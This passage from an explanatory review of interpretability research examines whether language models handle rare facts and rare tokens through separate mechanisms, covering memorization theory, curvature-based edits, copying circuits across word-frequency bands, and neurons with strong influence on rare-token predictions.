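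Even with a perfect ranking by frequency, the method's sample would be too small to include most rare facts. A fact stated a thousand times in a trillion tokens would appear, on average, 0.02 times in a sample of 20 million. The sample will mention France and Paris together often, but it will probably never mention a particular small company together with its chief executive. Any direction used only for that company will look flat, and the edit will remove it. This would happen even if the model looked up chief executives and capitals in the same way and only stored each fact in different weights. The drop is therefore good evidence that the model's knowledge of chief executives depends on narrowly used directions, but not that it uses a separate mechanism.

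The model's lower confidence about rare facts may also explain why they are fragile, so a fairer test would compare common and rare facts within one relation, matched on confidence before the edit. Researchers could also measure how strongly each group activates the flat directions. Merullo and colleagues measured this for whole tasks, and the results roughly predicted which tasks the edit would harm most. They say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on the flat directions, which might contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorized items.

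### Why a long tail has to be memorized

A model might need narrow directions for rare facts because it can't infer them from anything else it has learned. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows mathematically that a learner may have to memorize individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

The theory concerns classification and treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. In a sample of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/*n*, which has a fair chance of appearing again, or from a far rarer one that almost certainly will not. One example is not enough to tell which, so a learner has to memorize the useless singletons to get the benefit of the useful ones.

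Feldman defines the memorization of example *i* as

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

If a model labels an example correctly 95 percent of the time when trained on it and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

Feldman illustrates the size of the effect with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its expected error. Fitting none of them would add about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could not be much below 15 percent anyway.

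The argument applies only where the other examples do not reveal the answer. This is usually true of an obscure composer's birthplace, but less often of a poet's native language, which the surname may suggest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later theoretical support for memorizing singletons, but says it is unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

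Feldman's definition of memorization differs from the one in the Goodfire study. In Feldman's sense, a model memorizes a fact that the training data states once if it learns the fact from that statement. This excludes a sentence that appears ten thousand times, because removing one copy would change nothing. The passages that OLMo-2 recited word for word include web-page boilerplate and well-known quotations, which probably occur many times. The steep drop for memorized text therefore does not directly measure what happens to rare facts. The edit also did not remove every famous passage, since the model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution.

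### Can memorized items be localized?

Feldman's theory explains why a model should memorize rare items, but not where it stores them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for where image classifiers store memorized examples in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10 percent of the training images a random wrong label, which a model can only learn by memorizing it. For each image, they then switched off the trained network's most important neurons (whole channels, in most layers) one at a time until the network's prediction changed. On average this took 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same pattern for both groups.

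Maini and colleagues concluded that a few neurons are responsible for each memorized example. But a prediction that deleting five neurons can overturn may be fragile, because a mislabelled cat lacks the thousands of similar images that support a correct label. Deleting a few neurons is enough to break the memory, but others may also contribute to it.

A second experiment built the location of memorisation into the network's design. Each image had its own small set of neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image, while a larger shared set was always active. After training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the researchers switched off all the image-specific neurons. Accuracy fell from 99.3 to 3.1 percent on the mislabelled images and from 99.9 to 90.8 percent on correctly labelled training images. Most of the correctly labelled images that the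 network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, as Feldman's theory predicts.

Unusual but correctly labelled images are a better analogue of rare facts than randomly labelled images are, and memory of them was harder to trace to particular layers. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time and retrained it on typical images only. The network could still reach 100 percent accuracy on the unusual images whichever layer they chose, so no single layer was necessary for remembering them.

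Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a similar contrast in language models. They trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated material. One method removed the random strings with little harm to the model but was much less effective on the natural stories. Another worked partly on both but damaged the model's general ability more when removing natural text. The paper also proves, for a simplified network, that training tends to reuse general-purpose features for memorization instead of creating separate ones.

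Obscure facts usually appear in ordinary prose, so they are probably more like the natural stories than the random strings. Experiments on random labels and strings may therefore exaggerate how cleanly a model separates rare facts from everything else.

The curvature method has similar limits. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier instead of K-FAC. They first added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to the training set. When they kept only about the top 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the model recognised fewer than 30 percent of the noise images. They found no such separation in the last layer.

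In tests on real photographs with some wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues found the separation across the whole network when they calculated the curvature from only the correctly labelled images, but it broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. Merullo and colleagues calculated the curvature from a sample of ordinary training text, so their directions may also depend on what that sample contained.

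Bernstein and colleagues also explain how a curvature edit can remove useful knowledge. In a simplified linear model, they gave each noise feature a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes mixed with the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

where *d* is the number of noise features, *n* the number of training examples and *r* the number of useful features. With *d* = 100, *n* = 410 and *r* = 10, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 is stronger than any single noise feature, but an edit that discards the weakest directions would still damage it. A feature that is absent from most examples tends to have a low variance, so rare concepts are likely victims.

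Findings also differ on which layers matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced how training text influenced memorized passages in Pythia, a family of open research models. The influence was spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers and the feed-forward layers. Merullo and colleagues got their best results from editing layers 23 to 25 of 32. The two findings are compatible because the layers where a model learns a passage may differ from those where an edit best suppresses it. Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch for editing facts.

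Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language summary of the study, suggests that memorized items may be localized in another sense. Their weight directions may be scattered across layers and attention heads but still lie in the same region of the curvature spectrum, the region for directions that few inputs use.

### A separate memory by design

Developers can also store rare knowledge separately, partly to protect it from interference during training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* proposes that, in small models, updates from frequent tasks undo what the model has learned from a rare task before that task appears again.

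*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Apple that reduces this interference. It combines a small, always-active language model with a large bank of extra parameters. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued this way for four levels. Groups at each level can have their own block of parameters. When the model reads a text, the system fetches only the blocks for the matching groups. Training updates only those blocks and the small model, so a text about football doesn't change a block on chemistry.

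The researchers asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters answered correctly for 17 percent of the roughly 24 elements that its training text mentioned least. With fetched memory equal to about a tenth of its size, it answered correctly for 83 percent. In a 410-million-parameter version, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy across all the elements from 70 to 20 percent. This is strong evidence that the system had stored many of the atomic numbers in the bank.

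The models with memory also trained for longer, which explains part of their advantage. To control for this, Pouransari and colleagues trained a general block, the same size as the fetched blocks, that the model could use for every topic. On benchmarks that need specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 49.7 percent without memory, 51.3 percent with the general block and 54.9 percent with fetched blocks. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from matching the memory to the topic.

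The design separates knowledge by topic, not by frequency, so a chemistry block can hold common facts as well as rare ones. It shows that a model can store rare facts separately, but not that ordinary models do. Llama 3.2 1B, a conventional model, gave 96.6 percent of the atomic numbers correctly with or without an added memory bank.

### When popular facts are more fragile

The Goodfire edit harmed one of the less common relations most. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and checked which other facts the models then got wrong. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that shared an entity, and tested facts up to five links away from the false one. They defined a fact's popularity as the number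 of facts in the network with the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters. In all four, correct answers to popular facts were more likely to become wrong than correct answers to rare ones. False updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, a pattern that was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. In the three models whose attention they measured, updates to popular facts also changed the attention to neighbouring entities more than updates to rare facts did.

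They then tried to limit the damage by training the model to keep its original responses to a small set of other facts while it learned the false ones. Without this protection, 79.8 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers became wrong. Protecting popular facts reduced that to 68.0 percent, protecting rare facts to 71.6 percent, and protecting randomly chosen facts to 74.7 percent. Popular facts worked best, but if popularity is what matters, it is odd that rare facts worked better than random ones.

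The experiment included only facts that the model answered correctly at the start. A common answer is easier to guess, so some of the popular facts may have been lucky guesses that any disturbance could overturn. The measure of popularity also ignores the subject, so an obscure person's birth in London counts as a popular fact if many other facts in the network have London as their answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages rare and popular facts for different reasons. A model may lose rare facts because preserving them does little to reduce the training loss, while popular facts change because they interfere directly with the new information. This would fit the curvature results. If popular facts depend on directions that many other facts also use, they will survive an edit that preserves those directions but not training that changes them. Rare facts stored in narrower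 directions would show the reverse pattern, even if the model retrieved both kinds in the same way. This link is speculative, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure curvature and the Goodfire study ranked whole relations, not individual facts or answers.

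## Copying circuits for rare and common words

In studies of factual recall, gaps in a model's knowledge can look like a separate mechanism. Copying largely avoids this problem. If "copper" appears again after "copper lantern", a model can predict "lantern" from the earlier text, even if it has learned nothing about lanterns. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched the same models for copying circuits using rarer words and then more common ones. The circuits they found had different connections but appeared to carry out the same computation.

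### Copying gets worse with rarer tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes copying to attention heads called induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat", a second "The cat" makes the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat". Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers, which give each position information about the token just before it.

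The paper defines induction heads by their effect on repeated sequences of random tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that token rarity affects copying, although it should make no difference if copying were a fixed rule that works for any token. They gave models a random pattern of tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the pattern again, and checked whether they produced the target.

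Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the vocabulary as a proxy for its frequency. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most common character sequences first, so tokens with low numbers tend to be frequent. They drew tokens from successive ranges of about 1,000 numbers and tested models from the open Pythia family. Copying accuracy fell as the token numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.70 in the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the model with 12 billion.

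Longer training did not remove the effect. Copying first appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when its correlation with vocabulary number was close to −0.95. The correlation weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and then stayed there. The gap between common and rare tokens was also similar in models of different sizes, so Niu and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close it.

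But tokens drawn by vocabulary number can differ in kind as well as frequency. They may be punctuation marks, pieces of words or parts of computer programs. When the researchers used common whole words instead, the models copied 98.6 to 99.9 percent of the targets, a higher rate than for any vocabulary range, including the one with the most frequent tokens. The kind of token must therefore matter too.

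The gradual decline fits the shared-mechanism hypothesis, but accuracy alone cannot rule out a separate mechanism.

### Four bands of words

Bayat Makou and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, kept the task but controlled the words more tightly. They counted every token in the Pile, the 300 billion tokens of text used to train Pythia. They selected lower-case whole words that are each a single token and sorted them into frequency bands. To keep word length from affecting the results, they gave every band the same mix of lengths, which left 703 words in each.

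The last column of the table converts their band limits into approximate counts.

| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Occurrences in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3–4.5 | 390,000–1.3 million |
| Medium | 4.5–15 | 1.3–4.6 million |
| High | 15–54 | 4.6–16 million |
| Very high | 54–186 | 16–56 million |

Each sequence has five words, a target, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. All of them come from the same band. With made-up words, a sequence might read:

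"river table morning copper signal **bridge** lamp winter doctor paper engine valley button summer pocket letter river table morning copper signal"

The model should continue with "bridge". The ten words in between force it to look further back than the last few tokens.

A fifth condition, the control, mixes words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, the researchers drew three separate sets of words and generated 1,500 sequences from each set. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted one circuit for each combination of model, condition and set, 75 in total.

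The four larger models did well on the task in every band. Pythia-1.4b, the largest, copied 95.9 percent of the targets in the low band and 99.4 percent in the very high band. Frequency had a statistically significant effect only in Pythia-70m, where accuracy rose from 30 to 67 percent. Some of the decline that Niu and colleagues found may therefore be due to the kind of token, although their ranges also included much rarer tokens than these bands do.

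### How ACDC finds a circuit

The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC, an automated search algorithm introduced in 2023. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges carry the output of one node to a later one. Pythia-70m has 1,324 edges and Pythia-1.4b has 80,581.

ACDC needs a corrupted partner for every prompt. Here the partner replaces the second appearance of the five-word pattern with random words from the same band, so there is nothing left to match. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each connection *e*, it replaces the activation passing through with the one from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. It removes the connection for good if

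KL(intact model ‖ circuit without *e*) − KL(intact model ‖ current circuit) < τ

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. ACDC cuts a connection if doing so raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, which was about 0.0006 for Pythia-1.4b. For example, ACDC cuts a connection if the divergence rises from 0.1000 to 0.1004, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.1010.

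Whether ACDC removes a connection depends on which others it has already removed. Suppose two connections carry the same information. Removing the first does little harm while the second is intact, so ACDC removes it, and the second then becomes indispensable. On slightly different prompts, the harm from removing the first might be just over the threshold. ACDC would then keep the first and could remove the second, so the two searches would return different circuits for the same model.

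Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold per model using the control condition and applied it to every band. The circuits kept about 31 percent of the connections in Pythia-70m and 2.8 percent in Pythia-1.4b. In the four larger models, every circuit reached at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy on words from its own band. When the researchers disabled each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six.

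### Signs of separate circuits

At first, the circuits seem to depend on word frequency. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in either. In Pythia-160m, circuits from different draws of the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.589, compared with 0.557 for circuits from different bands. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 and was always reliably above zero.

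These gaps are small compared with the differences between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between a circuit for rarer words and one for common words would therefore also appear between two circuits for rarer words.

Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all four models above 70 million parameters, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In Pythia-1.4b, the low-band circuits averaged 2,567 connections and the very-high-band circuits averaged 2,024.

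Cross-band transfer means running a circuit found with words from one frequency band on words from another. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on words from the two more common bands, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer words.

Part of this 20-point difference arises because the rarer words are harder for any circuit. Even on words from their own bands, the low-band circuits scored 79.9 percent and the medium-band circuits 85.9 percent, an average of about 83. Using a common-word circuit on rarer words therefore lowers the score by about 11 points, but using a rare-word circuit on common words does not lower it, since the common-word circuits averaged about 91 percent on those words.

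If rare and common words relied on separate mechanisms, each group's circuits should do worse on the other group's words. Here performance drops only on the rarer words, as one would expect if the common-word circuits were smaller versions of the same mechanism, without enough parts to handle the harder cases. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* found the same one-sided transfer between circuits for rare and common facts.

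### Transfer efficiency

To see whether the differences between circuits matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the connections that distinguish one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band's words and on words from the other conditions. Transfer efficiency is

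average gain in the other conditions / gain in the circuit's own condition

A value near 1 means the added connections help with all words about equally. If they did something only rarer words need, the value would be much closer to 0.

In Pythia-160m, the core alone copied 61.8 percent of the targets. The added connections raised accuracy by 30.4 points in their own condition and by 28.2 points in the others, so transfer efficiency was 28.2 / 30.4, or about 0.93. The same number of randomly chosen connections added only 2.8 points. The results for all five models follow.

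| Model | Gain in own condition (points) | Average gain in other conditions (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 | 28.2 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 | 43.4 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 | 48.5 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 | 73.3 | 0.97 |

The paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition, but they appear to include more. In every model, adding them raises the score in the circuit's own condition by the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, to within rounding. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the core scores 12.4 percent and the full circuit 87.9. The added connections therefore appear to be everything in the circuit outside the core, including many that several conditions share. If so, the table shows that whole circuits transfer well but gives little evidence about the connections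 found in only one band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested those connections more directly by keeping only the ones that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the core and the full circuit, so connections found in only one or two conditions contributed almost nothing. However, one of the five conditions is the control, which favours common words, so a connection could qualify by appearing in the control and the two most common bands but in neither of the rarer ones.

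### A small advantage that remains

In the table, the gain is still 1.6 to 2.8 points larger in a circuit's own condition than in the others, and this advantage was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their disabling connections by substituting activations from the corrupted prompt. When they set the activations to zero instead, the advantage almost disappeared.

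That argument is convincing for Pythia-160m, where the added connections still raised accuracy by 12.7 points both in their own condition and in the others. It is weaker for the three largest models. Setting activations to zero damaged them so badly that the circuits hardly worked, which left little accuracy in which an advantage could appear.

The researchers also tried replacing activations with their averages, which did less damage. The advantage was again not statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was about 5 to 7 points, larger than in the original test. The results varied too much between circuits to rule out either chance or a modest degree of specialization. Even so, circuits with separate copying mechanisms should show a far larger advantage.

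### Why repeated searches disagree

Searches within a single band help explain why circuits can differ but do the same thing. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections found for a band appeared in all three draws. But when the researchers ran a circuit from one draw on the test words of another, it did about as well as on its own test words. The ratio of the two accuracies averaged between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model.

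Between 87 and 93 percent of the connections found in only one condition appeared in just one of the three draws, whereas 57 to 82 percent of the core connections appeared in all three. If rarer words needed special connections, ACDC should have found many of the same ones in each draw.

The core also contains the parts known to do the copying. In Pythia-1.4b, 25 attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the word that should come next, as induction heads do, and all 25 belong to the core. Most connections found in only one condition also involve attention heads, but these heads often attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

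Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". They argue that the model has several routes for the same information, and that small differences in the input determine which ones ACDC keeps. To check this, they ranked the connections with EAP-IG, a different method that estimates importance from gradients. Keeping only as many of the top-ranked connections as ACDC kept would leave out 59 to 84 percent of those that ACDC found in only one condition, but only 20 to 32 percent of the core. The connections that vary between bands therefore tend to be ones that EAP-IG ranks as less important.

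EAP-IG produced a second set of circuits, which shared 28 to 60 percent of their connections with ACDC's. Their advantage on the words they were found with never exceeded 4.6 points. This result adds only limited support, because in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's reached only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy. They needed up to five times as many connections to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

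Structural differences between circuits are therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms, whether the circuits come from different words or, as in other research, from different prompt templates. The researchers recommend running each circuit on every condition and repeating the search at least three times. Computing time is an obstacle even for models this small, since finding the 75 circuits and choosing the thresholds took about 736 GPU hours.

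### Counting connections or components

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used for their main results, keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation is more lenient and keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them.

Suppose an attention head has 50 outgoing connections, two of which are in the circuit. An edge-level test keeps the head's normal output on those two and corrupts it on the other 48. A source-level test leaves all 50 intact, so information can reach the output by routes outside the circuit.

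In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core copied 12 percent of the targets in the edge-level test and about 97 percent in the source-level test. A researcher who ran only the source-level test would conclude that the core explains copying almost completely. The gap between the two tests was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, so a high faithfulness score may be better evidence of which components matter than of how they are connected.

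### Swapping activations between bands

The researchers also tested the full models, without isolating circuits. They used activation patching to move the activation at the last token of a common-word sequence into a run on rarer words. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the target from the common-word sequence. In the four larger models, swaps succeeded at least 94 percent of the time, and success rates for swaps between frequency bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band.

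The experiment shows that the models end up with their answers in a shared format, but not that they compute them in the same way. The figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models. There, the swap replaced everything the model was about to use to choose the next word, so it would have succeeded however the model had arrived at its answer. In Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, only two layers remained after the swap.

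One clear difference between bands inside the full models was that predictions settled at later layers for rarer words. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer into a prediction as if it were the last layer. The delay between the very high and low bands was less than one layer in Pythia-70m and about seven of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4b. With a version of the lens trained to correct for differences between layers, the delay in Pythia-1.4b was still about five layers.

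Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay, though late feed-forward layers contributed slightly more for rarer words. The same copying process might take longer to outweigh the model's other predictions when the target is an unlikely word, or later layers might do some extra work for rarer words. The delay grew with model size, so it could be longer in models larger than those they tested.

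### Would the method detect two mechanisms?

To check that the search would find separate mechanisms if they existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer models on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it had to give the answer paired with a query token in a table it had memorized, ignoring the rest of the prompt.

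Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers broke copying but left the memorized answers intact, and disabling the feed-forward layers did the opposite. This established, before any use of ACDC, that the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

The researchers then extracted circuits from the six models as they had for Pythia. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789. For different rules, the overlap was 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from the sizes of the circuits alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

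ACDC can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. A separate mechanism for rare words might be much harder to detect, because it could share most of its parts with the ordinary one. The small models in this experiment were trained on tasks designed to separate their mechanisms, and the experiment does not show how large a difference must be before ACDC finds it in an ordinary language model.

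### A second task: subject and verb

Language models are rarely asked to copy random words, so the researchers repeated part of the study with subject-verb agreement. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. They used three bands of noun frequency matched for word length, each with 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns. They also included an unmatched band of very common nouns and a control, which brought the number of additional circuits to 75.

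Transfer efficiency across the three matched bands was between 0.94 and 0.99. Connections selected in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own words only in Pythia-410m, where it was 1.9 points.

The evidence for separate circuits was weaker than for copying. Circuits overlapped about as much between bands as within them, and those for rarer nouns were not consistently larger. In four of the five models, circuits for common nouns transferred better to rarer nouns than the reverse. This supports the view that the lopsided transfer in copying came from the size of the circuits rather than from anything rarer words require.

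Only the input words varied in frequency in this task, because the answer was always "is" or "are". The task therefore did not test how well a model produces rare words.

### How rare the words were

The study's main limitation is that its "low-frequency" words are not very rare. Even a word at the bottom of the low band occurs about 390,000 times in the Pile, so the results cannot show what happens to words in the long tail.

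The researchers had also planned a band of even rarer words, though each still occurs at least 110,000 times. Only 97 of these words were in lower case, too few to match for length, so the researchers analysed the band separately. In the three largest models, circuits from this band transferred better to the other bands than theirs did to it, as in the main study. This was not true in the two smallest models.

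A study of single-token words cannot test very rare words, because most rare words do not have their own token. Even the least frequent whole-word token in Pythia's vocabulary occurs about 270 times in the Pile. Copying may work differently for names made of several tokens.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have two kinds of induction head. Token-level heads copy one token at a time and are vital for copying nonsense strings. Concept-level heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole units of meaning. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

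The model might therefore copy a familiar name made of several tokens mainly through concept-level heads. It may not represent a name it has hardly seen as a unit, and would then have to copy it through token-level heads. If so, the model would copy common and rare names by different mechanisms, and experiments on single-token words could not reveal the difference.

Copying also requires no stored knowledge, which makes the comparison between bands cleaner but limits how far the result extends to facts. The Goodfire edit, for example, harmed recall much more than it harmed answering from a supplied text. A model could copy rare and common words in the same way and still recall rare and common facts differently.

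Finally, ACDC can miss differences between bands within a circuit. It keeps or cuts each connection at all token positions together, so it would not detect the model using the same connection at different positions for two bands. A follow-up check found small but statistically reliable differences of this kind. The model could also send different features through the same connection for different bands, which the study did not test. And because ACDC treats each feed-forward layer as a single component, it cannot show whether some of the thousands of neurons in that layer matter mainly for rare tokens.

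## Neurons that matter most for predicting rare tokens

Three papers from 2025, all led by Jing Liu of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, looked for individual neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models that matter mainly for rare tokens. All three report a small group with unusually strong influence on rare tokens, but they describe it differently. In May, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) called the group a coordinated subnetwork and compared it to a theory of human memory in which one brain system learns general patterns and another stores individual events. By September, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) argued that the neurons belong to machinery that all tokens share, rather than forming a separate module. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) supports the later view with further tests.

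### Replacing one neuron's activation

The papers examine only the last feed-forward layer, whose output goes almost directly into the prediction of the next token. Each neuron has an activation *n*, which varies with the text, and a fixed list of output weights *w*. It adds *nw* to the model's final activation *x*. To test a neuron, the researchers replace *n* with its average value *n̄*:

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

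They then measure how much the loss changes, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A neuron's influence is the average size of this change over the rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text.

The measure ignores whether the loss rises or falls. If replacing a neuron's activation halves a rare token's probability from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.69. If it doubles the probability to 0.04, the loss falls by 0.69, and the neuron gets the same score. A neuron can therefore rank near the top because it makes rare tokens harder to predict. The May paper does separate neurons that boost rare tokens from ones that suppress them.

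### The plateau

Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by influence. Most of the influential ones followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The great majority of neurons ranked lower and had almost no effect. For rare tokens, the top-ranked neurons lay clearly above the line, and the researchers call this group the plateau. For common tokens, the line continued to the top of the ranking. The pattern appeared in both model families and developed gradually during training.

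The size of the plateau is less consistent. It was around 1 percent of the layer in the September paper. In the May paper, it was 1.7 percent of the layer in Pythia-410M, or about 70 of 4,096 neurons. Liu describes it as the top 15 to 20 neurons.

### Coordinated, but in a module?

If the plateau were a module, its neurons should form clusters and receive information through attention heads dedicated to them. The September paper tested both predictions and whether the neurons are active together.

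To measure coordination, the researchers calculated each group's effective dimension, the smallest number of directions that account for 95 percent of the variation in its activations. The table gives this as a share of the group's size. Modularity measures how far a network divides into tightly linked clusters. A value of zero means the neurons are no more clustered than their overall link strengths would predict.

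| Model | Effective dimension, plateau | Effective dimension, random neurons | Modularity, plateau | Modularity, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The plateau neurons are only modestly coordinated. At the ratio for Pythia-2.8B, 100 plateau neurons would vary in 72 directions, compared with 89 for 100 random neurons and one for neurons that always rose and fell together.

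The May paper made the coordination sound stronger by reporting an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of plateau neurons, against 0.03 for random ones. But the correlations in its appendix never exceed 0.052 within a group, and in GPT-2 Large the boosting neurons were less correlated with each other than random neurons were. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity does not subtract each neuron's average, so two neurons that are usually active can score highly even if they vary independently.

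The evidence against clustering is weaker than the papers suggest. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are scattered because the difference in modularity was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. But plateau neurons had higher modularity in all five models, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the models were independent. (The paper's text attributes the first two pairs of modularity scores to much smaller Pythia models than its table does.) *No Clustering, No Routing* found modularity scores close to random, between 0.03 and 0.11 for plateau neurons and between 0.04 and 0.09 for the controls. However, it dropped weak links between neurons and measured the links by correlation instead of mutual information, which captures more kinds of dependence.

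The modularity test also can't show whether the plateau neurons stand apart from the rest of the layer. Both papers built the network from the plateau neurons alone, so they tested only whether the plateau divides into smaller clusters. If every plateau neuron were equally linked to every other, the plateau would be a perfect module, but its modularity would be zero. The correlations in the May paper come closer to the right comparison. In Pythia-410M, suppressing neurons had an average correlation of 0.052 with one another and 0.006 with random neurons, which is weak evidence of a separate group.

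Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL, removing the most important head lowered the plateau's activation by about 8 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 42 to 45 percent. A single head dedicated to the plateau is therefore unlikely, although several heads could still serve it together. The researchers give no figures for how much the same removals affected other neurons.

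### Neurons that adjust for frequency

Liu and colleagues took their method from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which had reported neurons in the last layer that respond to uncertainty. When a text gives few clues about the next token, it is reasonable to give each token a probability that matches how often it occurs overall. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions move closer to this frequency distribution as the model becomes less confident.

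Researchers found what they call token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small. These neurons help control how closely a model's prediction follows the token frequency distribution. Each one raises or lowers every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. To find them, the researchers measured the effect of replacing each neuron's activation, then measured it again while preventing any change along the log-frequency direction. If much of the effect disappeared, the neuron had been acting through that direction.

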